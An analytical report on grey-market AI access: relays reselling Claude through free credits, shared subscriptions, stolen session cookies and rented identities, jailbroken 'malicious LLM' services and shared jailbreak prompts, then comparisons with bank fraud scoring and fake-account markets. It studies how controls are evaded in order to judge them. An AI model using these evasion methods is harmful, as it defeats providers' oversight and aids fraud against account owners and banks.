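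Anthropic's ownership rule closed a legal route to its services. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), dated 4 September, says companies from barred regions had kept using the services through subsidiaries in other countries. The rule bars any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those regions. An Anthropic executive expected it to cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A company that lost access could turn to a relay or hide its ownership, as MiniMax allegedly did with its shell company. Relays were already selling access, so the rule probably gave them more customers.

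The identity check is the best test of Qian's claim, because passing it required something that sellers had not previously needed for Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to photograph a government identity document and take a live selfie. Qian's article, published on 5 May, cites the general ability of AI tools to produce convincing documents and faces, and informal conversations about agents who recruit people in Africa and Latin America. It also cites an earlier black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different human. Merchants in that market sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

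That is good evidence that someone could supply verified identities, but weaker evidence that relays were already buying them for Claude. The relays may not have needed many, because Anthropic never checks most accounts. Qian, for example, mentions using Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection without triggering the check. Australian children similarly had little reason to defeat age checks that platforms weren't running.

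Controls seem to attract existing fraud businesses more than they create new ones. This is worse for the provider because a new trade would take time to develop, while a seller who already verifies accounts at banks or cryptocurrency exchanges can do the same at an AI company almost immediately. These sellers could presumably also pass ChatGPT's age check or the identity check for OpenAI's cyber programme, though none of these investigations documents a sale of either service.

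Passkeys may be an exception. The login company Okta reports in *Free tokens for sale* that it has not seen them in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. Okta argues that requiring a passkey would make mass registration uneconomic, though a determined person could still open an account by hand. However, Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may have had no reason to deal with passkeys while so many services let them sign up without one.

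### How a relay can charge a tenth of the official price

Qian reports that relays usually charge 1 yuan for usage that officially costs $1. A yuan is worth about 15 US cents, so this is a discount of about 85%, within the 70% to 90% range that both Qian and Okta report. Lenhard found steeper discounts in June 2026, when the ten cheapest of 49 relays had median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%.

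Lenhard describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2 cents per dollar of credit, a discount of roughly 98%. The article misstates this rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would make the package far more expensive than buying from Anthropic. The correct figure is 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit.

Free credit explains some of these prices. Okta examined a reseller that charged 5% to 15% of the official price and openly attributed this to bonus credits on new accounts. Amazon's cloud service, which offers Claude to its customers, gave new accounts $100 of credit and another $100 for completing certain activities. At the reseller's prices, $100 of credit sells for $5 to $15, so unless the reseller has other income, opening the account has to cost less than that. Qian reports that relays also collect the $5 credit on new Anthropic accounts. At a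 tenth of the official price, that credit sells for 50 cents.

Start-up credits are much larger, up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. A second reseller told customers that its discount came from start-up credit. Reselling a $100,000 credit at a tenth of its value would bring in $10,000, enough to justify registering a company and writing a plausible application.

Relays also get cheap usage from subscriptions, because heavy use costs much less under a flat monthly fee than at Anthropic's per-token prices. A relay can divide one $200 subscription among several customers and limit how much each uses per hour. Relays also resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities. Chinese AI companies have bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI.

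Theft can reduce the cost to almost nothing. Some resellers pay with stolen cards, and others take over existing accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Thieves often get into accounts without a password, by using malware to copy the small file that keeps a browser signed in.

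Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* counted these files in a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released in August 2026. The collection contained 561 files for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired. A stolen account also comes with its owner's history and any identity check the owner has passed, so the thief doesn't have to wait for a new account to age.

### Other ways customers pay

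Some relays sell a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. On a medical benchmark, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 answered 37.00% of questions correctly through relays, compared with 83.82% through Google's official service. Customers who pay a relay to get around Anthropic's restrictions on Claude may likewise get a Chinese model instead.

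A relay can also make a customer use more tokens. Anthropic charges much less for text that its system has recently processed and stored, but when the relay moves a conversation to another account, the customer pays full price for the same text again. It is hard to tell from outside whether a relay does this deliberately.

Customers' conversations may be worth more to a relay's operator than their payments. Everything customers send and receive passes through the relay's server, including code, corrections and finished answers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap tokens were mainly a way to attract customers and that the profit came from selling the records. Qian could not verify how widespread this was. Anthropic later accused SenseTime, in its September report, of buying such transcripts from data vendors, which gives the claim some support.

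In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security also warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading at relays (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The warning may deter companies with valuable code more than Anthropic's bans do, because it concerns a loss to the buyer.

### Why cheap tokens don't mean a cheap gate

A relay can sell tokens below the official price even if each account is difficult to obtain, because somebody else often pays for the usage. Amazon may have given away the credit, a theft victim may receive the bill, or a data buyer may subsidise the service. The price of tokens combines the cost of evading Anthropic's controls with the cost of the usage, so a 90% discount does not show that the controls cost almost nothing to evade.

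The relay also spreads the cost of an account over many customers. Suppose it pays $30 for a verified identity and $200 for a monthly subscription, then shares the account among ten customers. If the account lasts 30 days, the relay spends $23 per customer. Doubling the identity's price to $60 would raise this to only $26. But if Anthropic banned each account after three days and the relay lost the rest of the subscription, it would need ten accounts a month and spend $230 per customer.

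The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that how quickly Anthropic finds an account matters more than how hard the account was to open. They also show why stolen cards and free credits are so useful to a relay, which loses little when an account it got for almost nothing disappears.

A relay's prices are more informative about access controls when its source of income is known. If its only income comes from reselling $5 sign-up credits for about 50 cents each, then opening an account must cost it less than that. This is good evidence that basic sign-up checks are cheap to pass, but it doesn't show what it costs to pass the selfie check or to keep an account with heavy traffic running for a month.

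### Counting relays and fraudulent sign-ups

Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers over eight days of scanning, and its count later grew to more than 80,000. Reports on this research in September 2026 therefore gave very different figures. *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026) gave 10,000, while the headline of Markovic's article gave 80,000.

Further scanning would also have found servers that were already running, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew eightfold. The number of servers also isn't a count of businesses, because one operator can run many servers, and a group of friends can install the free software to share a subscription. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, none of which had more than about 11% of the total, so no single hosting company could remove most of them.

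Team Cymru also saw more than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one group of 304 relays over eight days in late August. That averages about 13 addresses per relay, which suggests that many relays are small, although a whole office can share one address. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic, uploading about 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't see the content. Ordinary coding agents could also produce such a ratio, because they repeatedly send long files and receive short replies.

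Okta found a similar scale when it examined individual resellers. A configuration mistake revealed that one had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second also had fewer than 1,000 users.

Okta's best-known figure on sign-up fraud comes from an AI video company that offered free trials. The company logged more than 105,000 automated attempts to register from 251 network addresses, or about 420 per address. Okta's technical post dates the attempts between 1 June 2023 and 1 July 2026, but Kirk's article for Okta gives the period as one month in 2026. The year 2023 is probably a misprint for 2026, which would make the period exactly a month. The company would then have faced about 3,500 attempts a day, compared with fewer than 100 if the longer period is right.

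Okta counted attempts but didn't report how many succeeded. The case also concerns a video service, so it can't show how many fraudulent accounts get into Claude or ChatGPT.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that the company suspected of Chinese links rose above normal in the days after new US models came out. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, says its data can't confirm the cause. Still, the rise is consistent with buyers switching quickly to the newest model.

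### The $2 billion estimate

The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported in November 2026 that buyers of grey-market access to Claude had brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion (*Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд*, 2026). According to Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026), Vedomosti took 5% to 7% of Anthropic's January to September revenue of $33.24 billion, which gives between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

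The percentages come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares. But the filing describes a broader group than Vedomosti's headline does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the 5% to 7% came from customers who broke the company's rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) says this includes breaches of either its usage policies or its commercial terms. A customer in a supported country who paid full price and used Claude for fraud would also count.

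The $2 billion therefore overstates revenue from the unauthorised buyers Anthropic had identified, unless every rule-breaker was an unauthorised buyer. It could still understate revenue from all unauthorised buyers, because Anthropic can't count those it hasn't found. According to the filing, the estimate may change as monitoring improves.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much unauthorised use there is. A relay that runs on free credits brings Anthropic little or no money, while one that buys subscriptions brings in more. Two relays could therefore send the same number of requests but contribute very different amounts to the 5% to 7%.

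Russian demand can account for very little of the total. Lenta.ru estimates that the grey market in foreign AI models through Chinese relays is worth 100 million to 150 million roubles a month (roughly $1.2 million to $1.8 million). Nine months at that rate would be at most about $16 million, around 1% of Vedomosti's lower estimate, and the relays would keep part of it.

The filing shows that late detection has commercial consequences. Anthropic records revenue while it provides the service, so an account that breaks the rules for three months adds three months of sales before a ban. Faster enforcement reduces those sales and could slow growth, as Anthropic warned investors. The company still expanded its detection in August and September, and it expects the share of revenue from such accounts to shrink.

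### Who loses access

Bans cut off individual buyers, though they may hardly affect the market as a whole, since by Qian's account a new relay can start within hours. WIRED found users in China whose accounts Anthropic had suspended without warning despite their precautions. Lenta.ru reported that Russian users faced mass restrictions on Claude accounts in October and that middlemen were constantly looking for replacements. Experts it cited thought Anthropic had probably tightened its checks because of the share sale.

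An interruption sets back someone in the middle of a project, even if replacement tokens are cheap. Buyers also have little protection against fraud. Okta describes a seller who charged $40 for an account on the AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. A criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

If enforcement makes accounts scarce, resale prices should rise. Lenhard's discounts of 94% or more date from June, before Anthropic expanded its enforcement, so they can't show whether the later bans had this effect. A useful measurement would follow the same relays over several months and check which model they supplied, because a relay could hide a shortage by keeping its price constant and sending more requests to a cheaper model.

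Anthropic expects some banned users to return through replacement accounts. A relay customer may not notice that Anthropic has banned an account, because the operator moves the traffic to another one. The ban costs the relay money but gives the customer no reason to behave differently.

Stricter checks also threaten people who have broken no rule. According to Okta, Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones and later said it would remove it because it had developed other methods. Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, so a check based on time zone alone would confuse permitted users with barred ones. Qian notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, which probably reflects disguised Chinese traffic as well as local demand. Treating Singapore connections as suspicious would therefore flag both relays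 and legitimate local users.

A provider may also suspend victims of account theft, who then have to prove that somebody else was responsible for the suspicious use. People recruited to pass identity checks could find it harder to open a genuine account, because their faces and documents may already be linked to one that a provider has banned. Qian warns that criminals can also use those identities to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the person who sold a selfie to face the legal consequences.

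### Paying for a model that doesn't refuse

A customer who reaches Claude through a relay still faces the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model. Other sellers offer access to models that will help with crime. They either add a jailbreak to a commercial model or run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with few safeguards.

*Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. Its title is the name it coined for malicious services built on language models. It examined 212 examples from 2023. Only 14 were services sold on underground markets, and the other 198 were projects posted on two public platforms for sharing chatbots. It identified eight underlying models and recovered 182 prompts designed to get around safeguards.

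Prices were low. One service charged 78 cents for 50 messages, and another cost $64.98 a month. WormGPT, the best-known service, earned an estimated $28,000 within a few months. That is a decent income for one criminal, but very small compared with the relay market three years later.

Many people didn't need to pay for jailbroken access, because users shared jailbreak prompts online. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 of these prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They traced 131 communities of related prompts and found 28 user accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days, which shows how slowly the defences of that period responded to a public attack.

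Those results come from much weaker safeguards than GPT-5.3-Codex's, against which OpenAI's testers needed about 230 hours per complete jailbreak. The two tests covered different requests, so their results don't measure a trend, but they suggest that working jailbreaks have become harder to find. If so, each one should be worth more to a seller. Selling a jailbreak prompt as text is risky because a buyer can copy it and the AI company can buy it too. A seller who keeps the prompt on a server and charges for access prevents buyers from copying it and reduces the risk that the company will get it.

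The trade continued in 2025. The security company KELA, in its *2025 AI Threat Report*, counted a 52% rise in discussions of jailbreaking on criminal forums during 2024 and a 200% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools. Mentions include news, boasts and complaints, so they are a weak guide to sales. Cato Networks (2025) examined two newer services sold under the WormGPT name and found that one relied on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The Grok service depends on continued access to xAI, while the Mixtral service can run on the seller's own computers, where no provider can ban the account.

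A Microsoft lawsuit made public in January 2025 describes the closest link between resold accounts and jailbreaks. Microsoft accused a group, which it later named Storm-2139, of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services, altering what the services would produce and reselling the access. Customers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The group used the stolen credentials to get past checks on who could use the services, and its own software to get past checks on what customers could make.

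Sellers now also advertise "fewer restrictions" on ordinary AI accounts. Fixed Intel, which describes listings on a Russian-language underground market, considers many of these claims exaggerated. There is good reason for doubt because an old account normally gets the same refusals as a new one. The claim would be more plausible for an account with special permissions, such as one enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme, or for a service that adds its own jailbreak.

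Relay operators have a reason to avoid the most dangerous customers, because one person's request for help with an attack could get an account banned that ten others are paying to use. The relay program that Team Cymru studied includes a feature for auditing prompts, which an operator could use to block such requests or to collect valuable conversations. An operator using stolen accounts has less reason to screen customers, because they have much less to lose from a ban than one who paid $200 for a subscription.

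## Payment fraud

Criminals used stolen cards and rented identities against banks before these appeared in the AI resale market. Banks have scored payments by behaviour for decades, and European law requires them to report how much fraud gets through. Their record of how people respond to behaviour-based controls is therefore longer and better measured than anything AI companies have published.

### How a bank scores a payment

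A bank's classifier gives each payment a risk score based on features such as the amount and the terminal, as *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out what a bank must consider before it treats an online payment as low-risk, including the customer's past spending and transaction history, the location of payer and payee, and anything abnormal about the payment compared with that history. The bank must also look for unusual devices, malware and known types of fraud.

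Suppose a customer usually spends €20 to €60 during the day at shops near home. A €900 order for phones at 3 a.m., from a new device in another country, would look suspicious on almost every feature. A €45 grocery order in the afternoon would look normal even if a thief placed it. A thief who knows roughly how fraud scoring works therefore has a reason to imitate the customer's usual spending.

Imitating a customer's usual payments limits what a thief can take. It is also difficult, because the bank compares each payment with that customer's history, which the thief usually can't see. By contrast, a teenager trying to pass as an adult on ChatGPT only has to resemble adults in general.

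Fixed thresholds are much easier to evade than checks against a user's own history. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, describe older systems that raised an alert for any cash deposit above $10,000. Criminals learned to keep deposits just below the limit or to spread money over several accounts, much as relays spread requests over a pool of accounts.

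The same review cites a machine-learning system with false positives below 3%, compared with more than 95% for rule-based systems. These figures may not be comparable. The 95% is probably the share of alerts that are false, while the 3% could be the share of innocent payments that raise an alert. In that case, because suspicious payments are rare, most of the machine-learning system's alerts could still be false.

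### Changing patterns and late labels

A classifier needs examples labelled as fraudulent or genuine, but the true labels arrive late. Some customers rarely read their card statements, so a bank may not hear about a fraudulent payment for weeks. Investigators can label payments sooner, but they have time to check only a small share.

*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) summarises a training method that Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues designed around this delay. The bank waits a fixed number of days, δ, for customers to report fraud. Every day it retrains a classifier on investigators' feedback from the last δ days and on payments from the M days before that. If δ is 30, a new kind of fraud that starts on 1 March first appears among the older payments, whose labels are settled, on 31 March.

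Until then the bank depends on its investigators, who mostly see payments that the existing model flags as suspicious. If the model doesn't flag a new fraud, no investigator checks it and the model gets no early feedback about it. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* trains one classifier on delayed labels and another on feedback, then combines them with an adjustable weight. It also uses active learning, in which the system chooses which cases investigators should label.

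How much a fraud model degrades without retraining depends on how much payment patterns have changed since it was trained, so a figure measured at one bank during a quiet spring would not apply to another bank at Christmas. For example, a hypothetical model might catch 80% of the kind of fraud it was trained on but only 20% of a new type. If the new type grew to 30% of all fraud, the model would catch 62% overall.

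Some of this change comes from honest customers, who also spend differently during the holidays, and Dal Pozzolo's group treated some of the drift as seasonal. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that researchers mostly diagnose drift only after the error rate has risen, and looks for earlier warning signs in Belgian card payments from March to May 2015. A bank that sees its error rate rise still has to work out whether fraudsters have adapted or customers' spending has changed with the season.

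Retraining more often is not always better. In the theoretical model of loan applications in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025), faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants mostly fake their information.

### Accounts that behave well until they default

In "bust-out" fraud, criminals build their own account history instead of imitating someone else's, as a card thief must. They open a credit account and age it by spending modestly, repaying on time and accepting higher limits as the lender comes to trust them. Then they spend up to the limit and stop paying.

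Many of these borrowers are fictitious people with synthetic identities, which combine real details, such as a US Social Security number, with an invented name or date of birth. Children's numbers are useful to criminals because a child has no credit record and may not check for one until adulthood.

Ageing an account can cost little compared with the credit it brings. As an invented example, suppose a criminal keeps 20 such accounts for a year at $15 a month each, or $3,600 in total, and each reaches a $5,000 limit. If the lender catches none of them, the criminal can take $100,000. If it closes 18 in time, the criminal can still take $10,000 from the other two, so the fraud is profitable even though the lender caught most of the accounts.

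Better analysis of repayments is of limited help because the repayments are real. Until the last month, the account looks like a good customer's and has cost the lender nothing. The lender may also mislabel the loss afterwards, because there is no real cardholder to complain, as there is when a card is stolen. If the lender records the default as ordinary bad debt, it trains its fraud model to treat the account as that of an honest borrower who could not repay.

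A lender has more evidence when it compares accounts. Nie and colleagues cite work on visual tools that reveal connections automated classifiers may overlook, such as devices shared by fraudulent accounts. The lender can also raise credit limits more slowly or ask for stronger proof of identity before a large increase. Both measures burden young people and recent immigrants, who have short credit records for innocent reasons.

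A ChatGPT account doesn't gain a higher credit limit as it ages. But if an AI company gave long-standing accounts access to more permissive models because of their good record, users would have the same incentive to behave well for a year and then misuse the account.

### Where fraud went after chip cards

The magnetic stripe on an older payment card holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data useless at a terminal that requires the chip. But the number printed on the card still works online, so chip cards protect shops far better than they protect websites.

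Britain, which moved to chip cards and PINs in the mid-2000s, is the standard example of displacement. Counterfeit fraud in British shops fell, but fraud where the card wasn't present rose. Criminals also used copies of British cards in countries where terminals still read the magnetic stripe. Total losses from card fraud dipped at first, passed their earlier level within a few years and later fell again.

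Recent figures for the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) are consistent with that history. They come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The in-person shares in the table are the remainder after subtracting the remote shares.

| Card payments, 2024 | Share of payment value | Share of fraud value | Fraud per €100,000 spent |
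|---|---|---|---|
| In person | About 72% | About 17% | €7 |
| Remote | About 28% | About 83% | €91 |

Counterfeit cards accounted for only 11% of in-person card fraud, or about 2% of all card fraud. The EBA and ECB credit the global chip standard with limiting the use of counterfeits. Their data series begins in 2022, long after European banks introduced chips, so it shows where card fraud happens now but not how much of it moved there from shops.

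Chip cards were still useful even though they displaced fraud online. A criminal who moves online loses one source of income and has to compete with those already working there. Whether a control reduces total losses depends on how much more fraud the remaining channels can absorb, so a fall in fraud in the protected channel isn't enough to show that total losses fell.

### The European exemption for low-risk payments

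Since September 2019, a European regulation has required a credential gate called strong customer authentication to combat remote fraud. Customers must supply at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Asking for this at every purchase would annoy customers, so the regulation lets a bank skip it for a remote payment if a behavioural gate rates the payment as low-risk.

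The payment must have an acceptable score from the bank and be below a maximum amount, which depends on how much fraud the bank has had.

| Largest payment the bank may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

To calculate its fraud rate, the bank divides the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all remote payments of the same type. A bank with €1 billion of remote card payments and €500,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it may exempt card payments of up to €250. If fraud rose to €700,000, the rate would be 0.07%, and the bank would have to notify its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it would lose the exemption for payments between €100 and €250, and could use it again only after a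 quarter within the limit.

Auditors check the model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The bank is also liable for unauthorised payments that it exempts, according to the EBA and ECB. A bank that makes its gate too lenient therefore pays for the resulting fraud and may lose permission to use it.

The fraud rate for card payments exempted in this way fell from 0.10% in the first half of 2022 to 0.08% in the second half of 2024. Over the same period, their share of remote card payments made without strong authentication rose from 26% to 31%, so banks were relying more on the behavioural gate. This is the best evidence here that such a gate can stay effective when its operator keeps measuring and adjusting it, although the EBA and ECB advise caution about trends over only three years.

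The exempted payments had a fraud rate in 2024 close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments, even though banks had picked them out as low-risk. Careful selection may have lowered fraud about as much as skipping authentication raised it, or criminals may have aimed for payments likely to qualify for the exemption.

The EBA and ECB suggest the second explanation, because most types of exempted remote payment have a higher fraud rate than the 0.033% average for cards. That average is a poor comparison because it mostly reflects in-person payments, which have very little fraud. Risk-scored remote payments show no clear excess of fraud over other remote payments. The second explanation has better support among payments that merchants start under an earlier agreement with the customer, which had a fraud rate between 0.12% and 0.15% in 2024.

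A separate exemption lets a bank skip authentication for remote payments of up to €30. Any criminal can look up that limit, but the law also restricts how often the bank can use the exemption. It applies only while the total since the last check is at most €100, or while there have been no more than five such payments in a row. A thief who keeps every payment under €30 can still run into one of these limits.

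### From stealing the card to deceiving its owner

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones in 2024. For payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the ratio was three to one by value. The EBA (2025) concludes that authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed to stop.

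Those comparisons can't isolate the effect of authentication, because banks don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. Among bank transfers, authenticated ones had more fraud than exempted ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks authenticating larger and riskier transfers and exempting safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. For cards, the same practice would make authentication look less effective than it is, but differences between merchants could distort the result either way.

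Criminals who can't pass authentication can persuade the account's owner to do it for them, for example by posing as the bank. Such deception made up 65% of the value of transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, and deception accounted for all of the growth, rising from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion while all other transfer fraud fell slightly to about €0.65 billion.

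This looks like displacement, but the figures don't track individual criminals. Some may have switched methods, and others may have started with scams because social networks made victims easier to find. The credential gate doesn't stop this fraud because the real customer is signing in, so the bank has to rely on behavioural signals, such as an unusual amount or a recipient the customer has never paid before. OpenAI similarly keeps monitoring the verified members of its cybersecurity programme.

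More recent figures from Ireland suggest that losses are still growing. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter in 2025. More than 10% of the population said they had been victims of fraud that year, compared with 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

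In "friendly fraud", a customer buys a product and then falsely disputes the payment. The payment company Adyen warns that falling totals for payment crime hide a move towards consumer fraud that is harder to spot (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*). Adyen has a commercial interest in fraud prevention, but the difficulty it describes is real, because the customer makes the purchase and it therefore matches their normal behaviour.

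### How far the comparison with AI access goes

In most card fraud, the account holder notices missing money and reports it, which gives the bank a label, though a late one, for training its next model. A teenager who gets adult access to ChatGPT has no reason to tell OpenAI, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. Theft of an AI account is an exception, because the owner may notice the bill. For most other misuse, the AI company gets no label. These cases are therefore more like bust-out and friendly fraud, which the account holder commits, than like fraud with stolen cards.

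Banks also have a clearer financial reason to stop fraud, though its strength varies by type of payment. In 2024, customers bore about 38% of losses from card fraud but around 85% of losses from bank transfer fraud. Card fraud rose by 4% that year and transfer fraud by 24%. This is consistent with banks trying harder when they bear the losses, but it could also be because scams are harder to detect. An AI company may lose a subscription if it wrongly restricts an adult, while the harm from wrongly letting a user through falls mostly on other people.

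The EU is about to move more of the cost of scams to banks. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund a customer deceived by a scammer posing as the bank's staff, provided the customer tells the police and the bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up must compensate banks for these refunds. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* describes a broader duty to refund every payment that a scammer tricked someone into authorising, but Parliament's narrower account is probably more reliable.

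The EU's new payment rules will also require behaviour-based monitoring, and a bank that fails to monitor may have to pay refunds (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). EU governments adopted the text on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote on it (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after entering into force, so late 2028 is the earliest realistic date.

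Banks share information less fully than the comparison with AI companies might suggest. The new rules will let them exchange specified fraud data through a formal arrangement. The EBA and ECB think poor cooperation between countries may be one reason cross-border payments have so much more fraud. Still, regulators collect comparable fraud figures from every EEA country, whereas each AI company decides what to publish about its false acceptances.

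A bank can sometimes stop or recover a payment, but an AI company cannot take back an answer once the user has saved it. The new rules will require the receiving bank to freeze a transfer it finds suspicious. Faster payments leave banks less time to act. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the number of instant transfers in the EU countries with complete data grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, although the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the value of the payments.

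The European exemption also depends on a fraud rate, and AI companies don't publish an equivalent. A regulator could apply the same structure to age prediction by letting a provider rely on behaviour while false acceptances stayed below a limit, and requiring proof of age if they exceeded it for two quarters. Banks can calculate their fraud rate because victims report losses. To calculate its false acceptance rate, OpenAI would have to find out the true ages of a representative sample of users, including those who had lied.

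## Fake accounts and bots on social media

Social networks find it as hard as OpenAI does to measure false acceptances, because nobody reports a fake account that behaves like an ordinary one. Researchers have partly got around this by buying accounts they know are fake and counting how many the platform removes.

### What platforms look at, and why old accounts cost more

Early bots were fairly easy to recognise because they posted at high rates and regular times and had unusual connections to other accounts (*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, 2026). Botometer, a widely used research tool, combines signals like these with profile details and the text of posts to estimate how likely an account is to be a bot. *SecuritySnack* (2026), a report on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, advises platforms to check registrations for forms completed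 impossibly fast, accounts created in sequence and predictable email addresses.

*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) explains that platforms disable new accounts on weak, early signs of misbehaviour but, to avoid harming legitimate users, wait for much stronger signs before disabling older ones. Someone who buys an old account can therefore get away with more before being banned.

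One shop in DomainTools' survey advertised new accounts on X (formerly Twitter) for $9 and old ones for $20, though some of the shops may be scams. Sellers get old accounts by stealing them or by leaving new ones unused for months.

The number of websites selling accounts is a poor measure of the size of the trade. In December 2024, more than 100 newly registered websites offered aged or verified accounts, according to DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025). But 128 of the web addresses it lists had almost identical pages about Google Ads accounts and linked to each other, probably to raise one seller's main site in search results.

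### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

Thomas and colleagues conducted what is still the most detailed study of this market. With Twitter's permission, they bought accounts from 27 merchants roughly every two weeks between June 2012 and April 2013. Ten merchants had their own websites, five advertised on hacker forums and 12 used freelance job sites. The researchers obtained 121,027 different accounts, and Twitter gave them each account's registration and login records.

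The median price of a fake Twitter account was 4 cents, with prices ranging from 1 to 20 cents. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. Individual merchants' prices barely changed, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to the lack of pressure from Twitter's defences. Some merchants cheated by delivering duplicates, 3,317 in total, and by reselling 6% of the accounts after the researchers had paid for them.

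Merchants had an answer to every check at sign-up, but the checks differed in how much they raised costs.

| Check | How merchants got past it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sign-ups from one network address | Access to thousands of computers around the world, probably hacked | 79% of accounts came from different addresses |
| Email confirmation | Cheap email accounts bought in bulk | Average price of $47 per thousand, against $30 without it |
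| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups) | Solving services and repeated attempts | 92% of attempts failed |
| Phone verification, on Facebook | SIM cards, some from Estonia or Ukraine | $0.45 to $1.50 per account, against $0.10 without it |

Although 92% of automated attempts to solve CAPTCHAs failed, each attempt cost almost nothing, so merchants kept trying until enough succeeded. A platform that reported only the share of sign-ups it blocked would have greatly overstated its success.

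Phone verification raised account prices the most. Thomas and colleagues say that phone-verified accounts on other services cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts, but this seems to compare the most expensive Facebook account with the cheapest Twitter one. Verification multiplied the price of Facebook accounts by 4.5 to 15. Merchants still offered verified accounts, at a price that would be more of a deterrent to a spammer who needed thousands of them than to one who needed ten.

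Merchants also let accounts age before selling them. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's accounts had a median age of 323 days. This was safe because Twitter mostly looked for abuse such as spam links, which unused accounts don't post. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant.

### The mass suspension and what followed

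Thomas and colleagues built a classifier from traces that the merchants' software left at registration. The software generated names, handles and email addresses in repeated patterns and skipped steps that new users normally take. One merchant's program completed the sign-up form in a second or less.

The researchers applied the classifier to all accounts registered over the previous year and found several million that appeared to come from the 27 merchants. In typical months, these accounts made up 10% to 20% of those that Twitter suspended for spam. The merchants had earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from the accounts.

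The researchers had an advantage because they studied accounts that were already registered, and merchants can't change how those accounts were registered. They didn't expect the classifier to stay accurate once merchants could respond to it.

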